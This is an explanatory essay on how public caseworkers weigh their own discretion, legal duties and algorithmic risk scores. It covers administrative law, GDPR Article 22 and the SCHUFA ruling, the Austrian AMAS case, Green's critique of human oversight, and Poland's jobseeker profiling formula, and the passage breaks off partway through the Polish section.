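# How public officials reconcile their own judgement, legal rules and algorithmic recommendations in everyday casework

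## Discretion, legal rules and algorithmic advice: what a frontline official has to reconcile

Frontline officials are public employees who decide individual cases and deal with the people concerned. They include judges, police officers, licensing staff and caseworkers (the frontline officials in welfare, employment and child protection services). They have always had to apply the law while using their own judgement about the person in front of them. Many now also receive an algorithmic recommendation, which is a score, category, ranking or text that a computer system produces to inform a decision. The law, the official's judgement and the recommendation often agree. When they conflict, the official has to resolve the conflict, usually under time pressure, and may leave no record of doing so.

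### Why rules leave room for judgement

Most research on frontline officials starts from Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which called them "street-level bureaucrats" and argued that their decisions, added together, become the agency's policy. A legislature may set the level of a benefit and the categories of people who qualify, but claimants experience the policy as a caseworker's decision to approve or refuse their claim. Officials have this influence because they have discretion, the freedom that law and organisation leave them to choose between permissible decisions.

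Lipsky thought that discretion would persist because many situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions, and because the public wants officials to show compassion and flexibility as well as impartiality. He also doubted that more rules mean less discretion. American welfare regulations were so extensive and changed so often that staff could consistently follow only the most basic eligibility rules. Police officers had too many laws to enforce and could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw. In both settings, the number of rules left officials to choose which ones to invoke. Some frontline work does involve little discretion, and Lipsky's examples were traffic duty and gun permit applications.

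Officials also find ways around rules that they think are wrong. When New York State introduced mandatory life sentences for drug dealers, the law also applied to methadone patients who had occasionally sold a dose. Richard Kuh, a district attorney, began charging these patients with other crimes whose penalties he thought proportionate. Veterans Administration hospitals could at the time treat only inpatients, with an exception for people awaiting admission, but few of the people whom doctors treated under the exception ever entered hospital. After the agency allowed outpatient treatment, the number of "pre-admission" patients at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved straight to the new programme. Lipsky inferred that the doctors had been using the exception as a pretext. Kuh and the doctors left the rules as they were and changed how they described their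 cases, and an official who enters a case into a computer can do the same.

Zacka, who worked for eight months as a receptionist at an American antipoverty agency, makes a philosophical version of the argument in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). On his first day he had a short script for greeting clients, but by the afternoon a case manager had told him to send her anyone without an appointment who he thought needed to see her. Zacka holds that officials owe the public efficiency, fairness, responsiveness and respect, and that these duties often conflict. Spending extra time on one client's unusual situation is responsive, but it slows the queue and may be unfair to people who did not ask for extra time. Lawmakers can settle some of these conflicts through procedures, but if they try to settle all of them they prejudge cases that nobody has yet seen.

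The same tension explains much of the appeal of algorithms. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, described it as a choice between rules, which make decisions consistent and predictable, and standards, which let officials respond to circumstances. Governments adopt algorithms partly to predict more accurately and partly to curb individual discretion. Green worries that governments then lose the flexibility that justified having a human official.

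### Weak and strong discretion

In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished weak discretion from strong, a distinction lawyers still use. An official has weak discretion when applying a standard requires judgement, or when nobody can overturn the official's decision. An official has strong discretion when the authority that granted the power set no standard for its use. In the usual illustration, given in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sergeant ordered to form a team of the most experienced soldiers has weak discretion, since he must judge who they are and can get it wrong. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men has strong discretion.

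Most casework involves weak discretion. A caseworker deciding whether someone left a job "for good reason" has a legal standard to apply, and a recommendation can at best be evidence of whether the person meets it. An official has strong discretion if, for example, a statute lets them award hardship grants but gives no criteria. If they simply follow a ranking, they also adopt the criteria of whoever built it.

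### Kinds of mandate and kinds of recommendation

A legal mandate is a binding rule that fixes an outcome, a procedure, the factors that an official must weigh, or the use of a particular tool. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, distinguished law with an if/then structure, which programmers can turn into a decision tree, from law that only lists the interests an official has to weigh. A finer division helps in reading the evidence, because officials can be under several of these duties at once:

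- A rule that fixes the outcome: under Dutch traffic law since 1990, driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit brings a set fine whatever the circumstances.
- A duty to weigh listed factors: a licensing officer must consider noise, public safety and the applicant's record before granting a late-night licence.
- A duty to consider the individual case: a Dutch official who has an internal policy rule must still ask each time whether to apply it.
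- A duty to consult a tool: a judge must read a risk score before ruling on bail.

The duty to consult differs from the others because it requires the official to look at an algorithm's output but may leave open how much weight to give it.

Algorithmic recommendations differ as much as mandates do. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by what officials and citizens can do with them. In a rule-based points score, programmers write the rules by hand, as they did for several American states' eligibility platforms. Anyone with access can read these rules, but they can still be unfair. For example, a rule against applicants with more than six months of continuous unemployment could exclude women who had been on maternity leave.

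A risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a person to express the predicted chance of a future event. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses in child protection, rates families from 1 to 20 with a formula that its developers derived from past child welfare records. Auditors can inspect the formula's weights. Even experts cannot do this with more complex models, and an official who receives a score from one cannot explain why it is high. Even a simple model's score predicts an event, while the official usually has to decide a different legal question, such as whether a person meets a condition today.

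Language models, which generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing, summarise the file or draft the decision, so the official has no number to accept or reject. A summary that omits a relevant letter influences the decision without recommending anything. When a language model also explains its output, the explanation may not match how the model produced it. These differences between systems matter when reading research. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that 31 per cent opened with one type of system and then studied another, while 41 per cent drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

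### One case from intake to review

An invented case shows where an official's judgement, the law and algorithmic advice can conflict. Dana, a cleaner, has left her job and applies for unemployment benefit. The statute obliges the agency to pay people who have lost their work, allows it to refuse anyone who left "without good reason", and requires the caseworker to consider individual circumstances before refusing. The agency also requires the caseworker to first consult a risk score, from 1 to 10, for the chance of an incorrect payment. If the score is 8 or above, the system recommends holding the payment for investigation.

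At intake, Dana explains that she resigned because her employer moved her to night shifts and she looks after her father. The caseworker has to decide what sort of case this is, and then what to do about it. Kvakic and Larsson (2024), in *Caseworkers on the digital streets*, treat these decisions as separate uses of discretion, comparable to diagnosis and treatment in medicine. If the electronic form offers only "dismissed" and "resigned", the caseworker's duty to consider Dana's circumstances already conflicts with the form's categories.

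The caseworker has to resolve that conflict when entering data. Suppose the caseworker knows from experience that "resigned" raises the score, and believes that the employer in effect forced Dana out. Entering "dismissed" would be input adjustment, which means choosing what to enter into a system so that it produces the result the official thinks right. The caseworker would be following their own judgement but might breach a duty to record facts accurately, and the log would contain no record of their disagreement with the system.

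This caseworker enters "resigned", and the output is an 8. The number reflects how often the agency overpaid past claimants with similar records. It has no bearing on whether Dana had a good reason to leave, which is what the caseworker must decide under the statute.

At the interview Dana brings her new rota and a letter from her father's doctor. The model has no field for either. A caseworker who holds the payment anyway, because the score is high, shows automation bias, which means following a system's output even when other available information speaks against it. Bovens and Zouridis noted an early sign of this in a study they cited on expert systems. Most errors arose where the system supported only part of the decision, because officials there relied on it too heavily. The opposite failing is symbolic compliance, which means consulting a required tool for the record without letting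 it affect the decision. A caseworker does this if she makes up her mind at the counter and then opens the score only because she has been instructed to. Both habits are hard to reconcile with the duty in administrative law to keep an open mind.

If the caseworker pays Dana at once, the decision is an override, a recorded decision that departs from the algorithmic recommendation. Researchers often report an override rate, the share of recommendations that officials don't follow. A low rate is easy to misread because it may mean that the recommendations are good, that officials defer to them, or that officials adjusted the inputs until the recommendation matched their own judgement.

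The written reasons have to connect the facts to the statute, and "The score was 8" does not do that. If the score in effect decided the matter, data protection law may give Dana further rights. If a language model drafts the letter, it may produce a fluent paragraph about good reasons for leaving work that describes considerations the caseworker never weighed.

Finally, a supervisor checks the file. Supervisor sign-off is one of the oldest controls on discretion, but its effect depends on what the supervisor sees. If the agency requires a written justification for every override but none for following the score, agreeing with the score takes less work, whatever the statute requires. The caseworker may know this from the start, and if so, the expected check has already influenced what she entered in the file.

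### Does technology remove discretion or move it?

Scholars were debating how computers affect discretion long before language models. Bovens and Zouridis based their account on two Dutch agencies. In the early years, officials who awarded student grants had great leeway. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Each automated step required the agency to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new statute in 1986, staff typed in forms, and a person assessed a case only if the student objected. Traffic enforcement changed faster. Police officers could once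 let speeding drivers off with a warning, but from 1990 cameras and a central computer issued fixed fines.

Bovens and Zouridis described the change as a passage through three types of organisation.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of technology | Supports staff | Leads the process | Decides |
| Human involvement in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Central staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
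| Discretion of those who carry out the law | Ample | Little | None |

In this account, discretion moves to the people who write the software, because they must define vague terms and choose how to link databases. The designers of the student grant system had to turn the rules on travel expenses into code, and an administrative court later rejected their reading of the law. Bovens and Zouridis welcomed the end of decisions about cars and sewing but saw a new kind of arbitrariness in systems too rigid to allow for special circumstances. They limited their thesis to agencies that process many formalised cases, and expressly excluded judges, teachers and health workers. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens later revisited the thesis with two newer case studies.

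Other writers doubted that officials lose so much discretion. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, reviewed what was then a small literature and distinguished the curtailment thesis, that technology reduces or abolishes frontline discretion, from the enablement thesis, that it gives officials and citizens additional resources for action. Kvakic and Larsson observe that the officials Buffat describes as enabled are mostly those who work around a system or manipulate it. Their own focus groups with 26 Norwegian child welfare caseworkers suggested that the need for discretion also grew in more ordinary work, because social media and search engines gave caseworkers more information to look for and there were few guidelines on whether they could use it. Gordon, Harlow and colleagues, in *Data Discretion*, likewise found that municipal officials who moved to screens during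 the COVID-19 pandemic kept making discretionary decisions, many of them about collecting and using data. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) report that some frontline workers used a digital tool only in part and preferred their usual dealings with clients.

If the curtailment thesis is right, officials in the same agency should come to treat like cases alike and rarely override recommendations, and disputes should increasingly concern how designers translated the law into code. The effect should be strongest where the law has an if/then form and weakest where officials must weigh interests. If the enablement thesis is right, results should still depend on which official handles the case. The values officials enter should cluster on whichever side of a threshold gives the result they want, and officials should cite scores when doing so helps them persuade a manager or a client. A low override rate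 is compatible with both theses, so to tell them apart a researcher has to see what officials knew and what they entered before the recommendation appeared.

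## What the law asks of an official who receives an algorithmic recommendation

Judges who review official decisions must also work out, from a file and a result, what the official knew and whether the official decided the case or only passed on a system's output. Administrative law, which governs the use of public power, had rules on this long before agencies used computers. European data protection law has since added a specific rule on automated decisions.

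### Duties older than computers

An official may act only on a legal basis. In the invented case of Dana, the cleaner who resigned after her employer moved her to night shifts, the statute lets the agency refuse to pay people who left work without good reason. To withhold her money because of a high risk score, the agency needs a separate rule allowing it to suspend payment during an investigation. It also needs legal authority to compute the score, because doing so puts her personal data to a further use. Lawyers disagree about how specific that authority must be, and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected to jobseeker profiling on this ground in 2018.

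Officials who have discretion must keep using it. An authority fetters its discretion when it applies a fixed policy without considering whether a case might be an exception. The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970). The Board could pay grants towards industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders at roughly £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that an authority handling a great many applications will develop a policy, even a very precise one, as long as it remains willing to listen to an applicant who has something new to say.

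A threshold on a risk score works much like the £25 limit. The agency may start from the recommendation to hold payments scored 8 or above, but the caseworker must still read the letter from Dana's father's doctor and be willing to pay her. An office can also fetter its discretion without adopting a policy, if its staff get into the habit of holding every high-scoring payment without reading what claimants bring.

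When a statute gives a decision to a particular person, that person must make it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), an English judge quashed a refusal of permission to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. In effect, the agriculture minister had decided the application without any power from Parliament to do so. The housing minister could have asked for his colleague's opinion and given it great weight. By analogy, a caseworker may treat a score as evidence, but one who suspends every payment the system flags has left the decision to the people who built the model. Legislation can authorise automated decisions, as section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 does by allowing a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

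Officials usually have to give reasons as well. Under section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, the reasons for a discretionary decision should show the considerations on which the authority based it. A caseworker who cites a score without being able to explain it does not meet that standard. A paper printed by the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists the duty to give reasons, lawful administration and effective legal protection as possible tests of an AI-supported decision. In practice, legal protection depends on reasons, since a claimant who does not know why the agency refused her cannot tell a court what the agency got wrong.

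These duties concern how an official reaches a decision, and none of them forbids following a recommendation. A caseworker who agrees with the score may therefore have complied with all of them or with none.

### Germany's limit on full automation

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it can choose the outcome, for example when a statute provides that it "may" revoke a licence. A margin of assessment is the leeway courts give authorities in applying certain legal terms, for example when examiners grade a candidate.

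The section protects less than it seems to, because German courts normally review vague statutory terms in full, as if they had one right answer. Applying a phrase like "without good reason" takes judgement, but the phrase usually leaves the authority no margin of assessment, so the only remaining barrier to automation is that a legal provision must permit it. Section 24 of the same Act also requires an authority that uses automatic means to take account of relevant statements by the person concerned that the automated process would miss. A separate code covers social benefits and permits full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

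Section 35a also covers only decisions in which no person takes part. If an authority gives its caseworkers a recommendation and a button marked "approve", the section does not apply, and a claimant has to rely on the older duties.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, sets a similar boundary. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

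The EU Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that having a human decision-maker at the end of the process does not always put an organisation outside the article. Many organisations had read the word "solely" to mean that it always did. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends the figure to banks. SCHUFA appeared only to supply information, while the bank decided on the loan.

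*Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), reproduces the EU judges' reasoning at length. The judges first read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was plainly automated profiling. They then asked whether it significantly affected the person, and relied on the referring German court's finding that the bank refused the loan in almost every case when the score was too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it in this way.

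The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, neither company would have to explain the score. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the bank would generally not have the information needed to explain it. The judges added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has complained.

After the judgment, what determines a decision matters more for a public agency than who signs it. If caseworkers hold nearly every payment scored 8 or above, the score may be the decision, regardless of who has final responsibility under the agency's manual, though an override rate alone cannot settle the question. How much influence is enough remains open, because the German case involved refusal in almost all instances and the judges did not have to set a lower limit.

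### The Austrian jobseeker system

The first major test in public casework came from Austria, where the Public Employment Service (AMS) began developing the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) in 2016. Its statistical model estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The model used ten kinds of data: age group, sex, group of countries of nationality, education, health impairment, care responsibilities, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the current case with the agency. The result placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects.

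AMS wanted to direct most of its spending to the middle group. People in the low group could still use 90 to 95 per cent of support measures but not expensive specialist training, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker, settle on a support plan and record any disagreement. The agency piloted the system from the end of 2018 and planned to make it compulsory on 1 January 2021.

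On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the processing from that date unless AMS had found a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that the employment service statute described the agency's tasks only in general terms, whereas profiling produced new information about people, and a statute would have to mention this expressly. It also thought that AMAS fell under Article 22. Internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the authority considered that the guidelines did not bind AMS and that nobody outside the agency could enforce them. It could not rule out that some advisers would rely on the profile alone.

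The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. It held that the statute's list of permitted data was a sufficient legal basis, and that data protection law did not distinguish between a person and a program weighing the same facts. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. The data protection authority had warned that shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court considered this a question of whether AMS prevented misuse, separate from whether the processing was lawful, so it did not examine how advisers worked.

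The authority appealed, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment before ruling on 21 December 2023. It agreed with the lower court that there was a general legal basis, because the statute listed the data and tied their use to the agency's tasks, which was clear enough even for health data. But it held that the lower court had applied the wrong test under Article 22. The fact that the adviser made the final decision could not settle the Article 22 question, because the bank in the SCHUFA case had also made the final decision. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not classify people exclusively by the score, but the score could still have determined the result.

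If it did, AMS would need a law that specifically allowed such decisions and protected the people concerned. The judges could see no such provision in the employment service statute, so the case depended on what advisers did with the score. The lower court had made no findings about which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the lower court's judgment and required that court to hear the parties.

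On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, this time because it found that advisers' involvement was substantive. The facts about their work that it relied on, as PPC Land reports them, were these:

- Advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing their prospects.
- Training taught them to look for things the model left out, such as motivation, housing, debts and details of qualifications. The model recorded education on a scale of only three levels.
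- They could correct the calculated value, and had to do so when their own assessment differed. The system could not overwrite a correction.
- They received an explanation of each classification and could ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check whether it was plausible.
- AMS monitored how often advisers changed the result, so that it could intervene if someone accepted it routinely.
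- Advisers had to explain their assessment and document disagreements, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court answered that it saw no indication that these advisers would use AMAS as the decisive factor despite their instructions and the controls. Most of the facts on the list concern what AMS told and equipped its advisers to do. They are good evidence that advisers could depart from the score, but weaker evidence that they did. To establish that, a court would want to know how often advisers changed a classification and what they had learned in the interview when they did.

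Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a record kept by the EU agency for living and working conditions, reports that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still bring an extraordinary one. AMS's victory had no practical effect because it had already deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020. In The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, explained that the deletion was necessary because the ban had also covered storage of the data, and he put the loss at around €2.5 million. He ruled out a revival and thought that an agency starting today would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations.

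Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of a larger package of amendments to the GDPR. The Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) predicted in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that negotiations on the package would take at least two to three years.

### Tests of meaningful human involvement

The Austrian judges were looking for meaningful human involvement, which requires that a person have the authority, information and time to change an automated result. European data protection authorities had already warned in joint guidelines that organisations could not avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", but they did not specify what an organisation would have to do instead.

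The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) tried to fill the gap with *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft published for consultation in March of that year. It addresses both the people who design a review process and the "assessors" who carry it out. The AP asks whether assessors can use information that the algorithm lacks, whether they can disregard or correct its data, and on what basis they may go against its result. It warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to decide which facts are relevant.

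In the draft's everyday examples, an algorithm flags an unusually high amount as possible fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or draws the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. An assessor can spot the misplaced comma at a glance but may need to telephone about the address. The draft also describes an interviewer who doubts that an applicant can lead a team, then sees that the algorithm has rated the applicant 9 based on a cover letter. Despite having formal authority to disagree, the interviewer may give way because an impression is harder to defend than a number.

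The AP draft also covers working conditions, including screen layout, the order in which information appears, workload, training and monitoring. This makes the Dutch test stricter than a rule that a person must sign the decision, which an office could satisfy while giving its caseworkers three minutes a file. But the authority stresses that its questions are not a checklist, and that meaningful intervention does not make an inherently unethical decision acceptable.

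The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that authorities use to assess eligibility for public benefits, as well as systems for listed uses in policing, migration and the courts. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two competent people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

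Article 26 places duties on the user, which in this context is usually the agency. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it uses such a system in decisions about them. These articles therefore require the agency to enable caseworkers to catch the system's errors, but they place no general duty on an individual caseworker to do so.

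These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. Article 22 of the GDPR and national administrative law apply in the meantime.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, in force since February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

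Failing the test now has milder consequences. The older rule prohibited solely automated significant decisions, with a few exceptions, whereas the new one generally permits them, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive information such as health data. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A British agency that wants to automate a decision therefore has less reason to present a caseworker's click as a human decision. The definition still matters, because if the agency does so anyway, the person concerned may lose those safeguards. The UK regulator had already advised that a "rubber-stamped" decision is still subject to the rules.

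### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these tests assume that an official with enough authority, training and time can notice when a recommendation is wrong. Green disputes that assumption. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". His argument can be set out in five steps:

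1. Government algorithms can be inaccurate, biased or blind to individual circumstances.
2. Policymakers respond by allowing their use on condition that a person oversees each decision.
3. That condition protects the public only if people can recognise bad recommendations and correct them.
4. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
5. Oversight rules therefore offer little protection, yet they make flawed tools appear safe and move the blame for errors to frontline staff.

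Most of the argument depends on the fourth step. Green cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice and rejected accurate advice. He also criticises the measures usually meant to make oversight meaningful. Judges in many American courts already have authority to override risk scores and often use it to detain people whom the tool recommended for release. In several studies, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training did not remove automation bias. The structure of oversight is also a problem, because agencies buy a model that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

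The fifth step is about politics and responsibility. Green notes that Austria's AMS praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere second opinion when critics objected. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, who had not chosen the system.

He finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consult a risk score at sentencing, but it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. A risk score cannot improve sentencing if it may never change a sentence.

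Green proposes to move the main control from the individual decision to the agency's choice to adopt the tool. The agency would first have to justify that choice in writing. Some uses would be ruled out however accurate the system, and he puts police facial recognition in this group. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

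| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved only as far as research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved only as far as research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm would have to test the combination before using it, first with members of the public and then with its own staff in a simulated setting. It would publish the results, and an elected body or a public consultation would have to approve the plan. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The proposal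 would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas the Austrian court in 2025 in effect put it on the critics when it found no indications that advisers deferred to the score.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, also starts from research showing that overseers are unreliable, but he proposes designing oversight around that weakness, as democracies do with officeholders. This could be done, for instance, through collective decisions, limited mandates and accountability. The Dutch authority has a similar aim when it asks about workload and screen layout. Green accepts that better design may help, and mentions asking officials for a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation, but he says the size of the benefit is an open question.

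Another objection is that officials find it hardest to check a superior predictor when they have the same information as the model. Dana's caseworker has a rota and a doctor's letter that the model never received, and can see that they matter without being good at statistics. An evaluation in Allegheny County, which Green himself cites, found that child protection staff corrected many of the tool's errors. Green would answer that extra information is not enough, because people who see a risk score give risk more weight than they otherwise would. Together, these points weaken any general claim that officials can or cannot oversee algorithms, and are a reason to test each workplace separately.

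Human involvement can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. Officials owe claimants a hearing, an open mind and reasons for the decision, whether or not these reduce the error rate. Green's position allows for this, since he would leave decisions that need much discretion mainly or wholly to people. He objects to agencies using a human reviewer to justify a tool they could not otherwise defend.

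Green's alternative also depends on institutions that can fail. Councillors and members of the public may find it as hard to judge a validation study as caseworkers find it to judge a score, and Green concedes that nobody has yet worked out how to secure robust public participation. In Austria, an outside regulator intervened before a tool became compulsory. The courts took five years to decide whether the regulator had been right, and AMS had deleted the system long before then.

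## From statute to counter: the profiling of jobseekers in Poland, 2014 to 2019

Unlike Austria's system, Poland's system for profiling jobseekers went into daily use, and it was compulsory. Local employment offices applied it to registered jobseekers for five years, and researchers have since compared what parliament enacted, what the software calculated and what caseworkers did with the result.

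The labour ministry kept the profiling formula secret because it expected jobseekers who knew the scoring to tailor their answers. In 2014 the online magazine Dziennik Internautów published leaked instructions for staff. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, then sued to obtain the formula and won in April 2016. The sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and several co-authors did much of the later research. She had previously worked with Panoptykon, but many of the team's most damaging figures come from the ministry's own reports.

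### What the law asked for

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace the reform to a shortage of support for jobseekers. In 2011 fewer than 13 per cent of those registered received training, subsidised work or similar help. The law gave priority to people at greater risk, such as the long-term unemployed and single parents, but it defined these groups so broadly that about 90 per cent of jobseekers belonged to one, and caseworkers had to choose among them. Registration brought free health insurance, and offices complained that many people signed up for that alone.

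In March 2014 parliament divided jobseekers into three "profiles of assistance". An office had to assign each person a profile straight after registration, setting the range of help "appropriate" to the person's "needs". The statute listed the help available under each profile but gave no criteria for assigning people to them. It left the criteria to the labour minister, instructing the minister only to take into account the aim of improving the jobseeker's chances of work.

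| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed employability | High | Average | Low |
| Help available | Job placement, with other services in "justified" cases | Placement, counselling, training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs, start-up money | Outsourced services and optional local programmes |
| Longest period for the support plan | 180 days | 540 days | 720 days |

The programmes for profile III hardly existed in practice, so the profile shut people out of most support. But people in profile III kept their health insurance without having to look for work, whereas people in profile II could lose their registration, and their insurance with it, if they refused to cooperate.

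The minister's regulation, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2014), required offices to consider fifteen factors under two headings. "Distance from the labour market" covered obstacles to finding work, including age, sex, education, disability, time out of work and how far the person lived from employers. "Readiness to enter or return to the labour market" covered attitudes and conduct, such as commitment to the job search, availability, reasons for registering and willingness to cooperate with the office.

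The regulation assigned no weights to these factors, so caseworkers had to weigh them for each person. A caseworker could decide that living in a remote village mattered a great deal for one person and hardly at all for another who owned a car, and a Polish court later read the rules as allowing this flexibility. But the regulation also required offices to process the information in the ministry's computer system, which had already given the factors weights.

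### How the formula worked

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software took the answers to eight of them from the registration record, and a caseworker entered the other sixteen while interviewing the jobseeker. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". The software added the points into two sums, D for distance and R for readiness, multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs. With a and b as the coefficients, the calculation was:

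score = a × D + b × R

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020) gives the cut-offs for a simple total of the points, which amounts to setting both coefficients to 1. A total above 22 put a person in profile II, and a total above 59 put them in profile III. The maximum was 155.

Marta, an invented jobseeker, is 54 and lives in a village far from any large employer. She left school after lower secondary and has been out of work for 26 months. The points below come from the ministry. The example assumes that both coefficients are 1 and that her answers to the remaining questions earn no points.

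| Question | Marta's recorded answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 or over | 5 |
| Sex | Female | 1 |
| Education | Lower secondary | 8 |
| Foreign languages | None | 7 |
| Time out of work | 24 months or longer | 6 |
| Place of residence | Village far from the labour market | 5 |
| Main reason for registering | Health insurance | 4 |
| Would register if insured elsewhere | No | 4 |
| Expects to find work | No chance, the office should find it | 7 |
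| Prepared a CV or letter in the last month | No | 4 |
| Would take a minimum-wage job | Yes, under certain conditions | 1 |
| Motive apart from income | Providing for herself and her family | 1 |
| When she could start | Not able to tell | 8 |
| **Total** | | **61** |

Marta's last answer put her in profile III, with 61 points. Asked when she could start work, she said it depended on finding someone to sit with her mother, and the caseworker selected "I'm not able to tell". If the caseworker had selected "immediately", which earned no points, her total would have been 53, and she would have been in profile II and could have applied for training.

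Her background alone gave her 32 points, so no answer in the interview could have put her in profile I. Two questions about health insurance added 8 points to her score because she wanted coverage to which she was legally entitled. Every woman started with one point, while men started with zero.

Some of the weights are hard to explain as estimates of anyone's chances of finding work. Lacking a foreign language cost 7 points, while being out of work for a year and a half cost 2. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), found the reason in the ministry's statistical reports. The designers had adjusted the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how closely the answers on a scale vary together. For a scale of k questions it is:

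alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the answers / variance of the total)

Psychologists use this measure for tests in which all the answers are supposed to reflect one hidden ability, such as mathematical skill. They usually want a value above 0.7, but the Polish designers settled for 0.6. By changing the points, the designers raised the readiness scale's value from 0.395 in the 2013 pilot to above 0.7. The distance scale had not reached 0.6 by December 2014.

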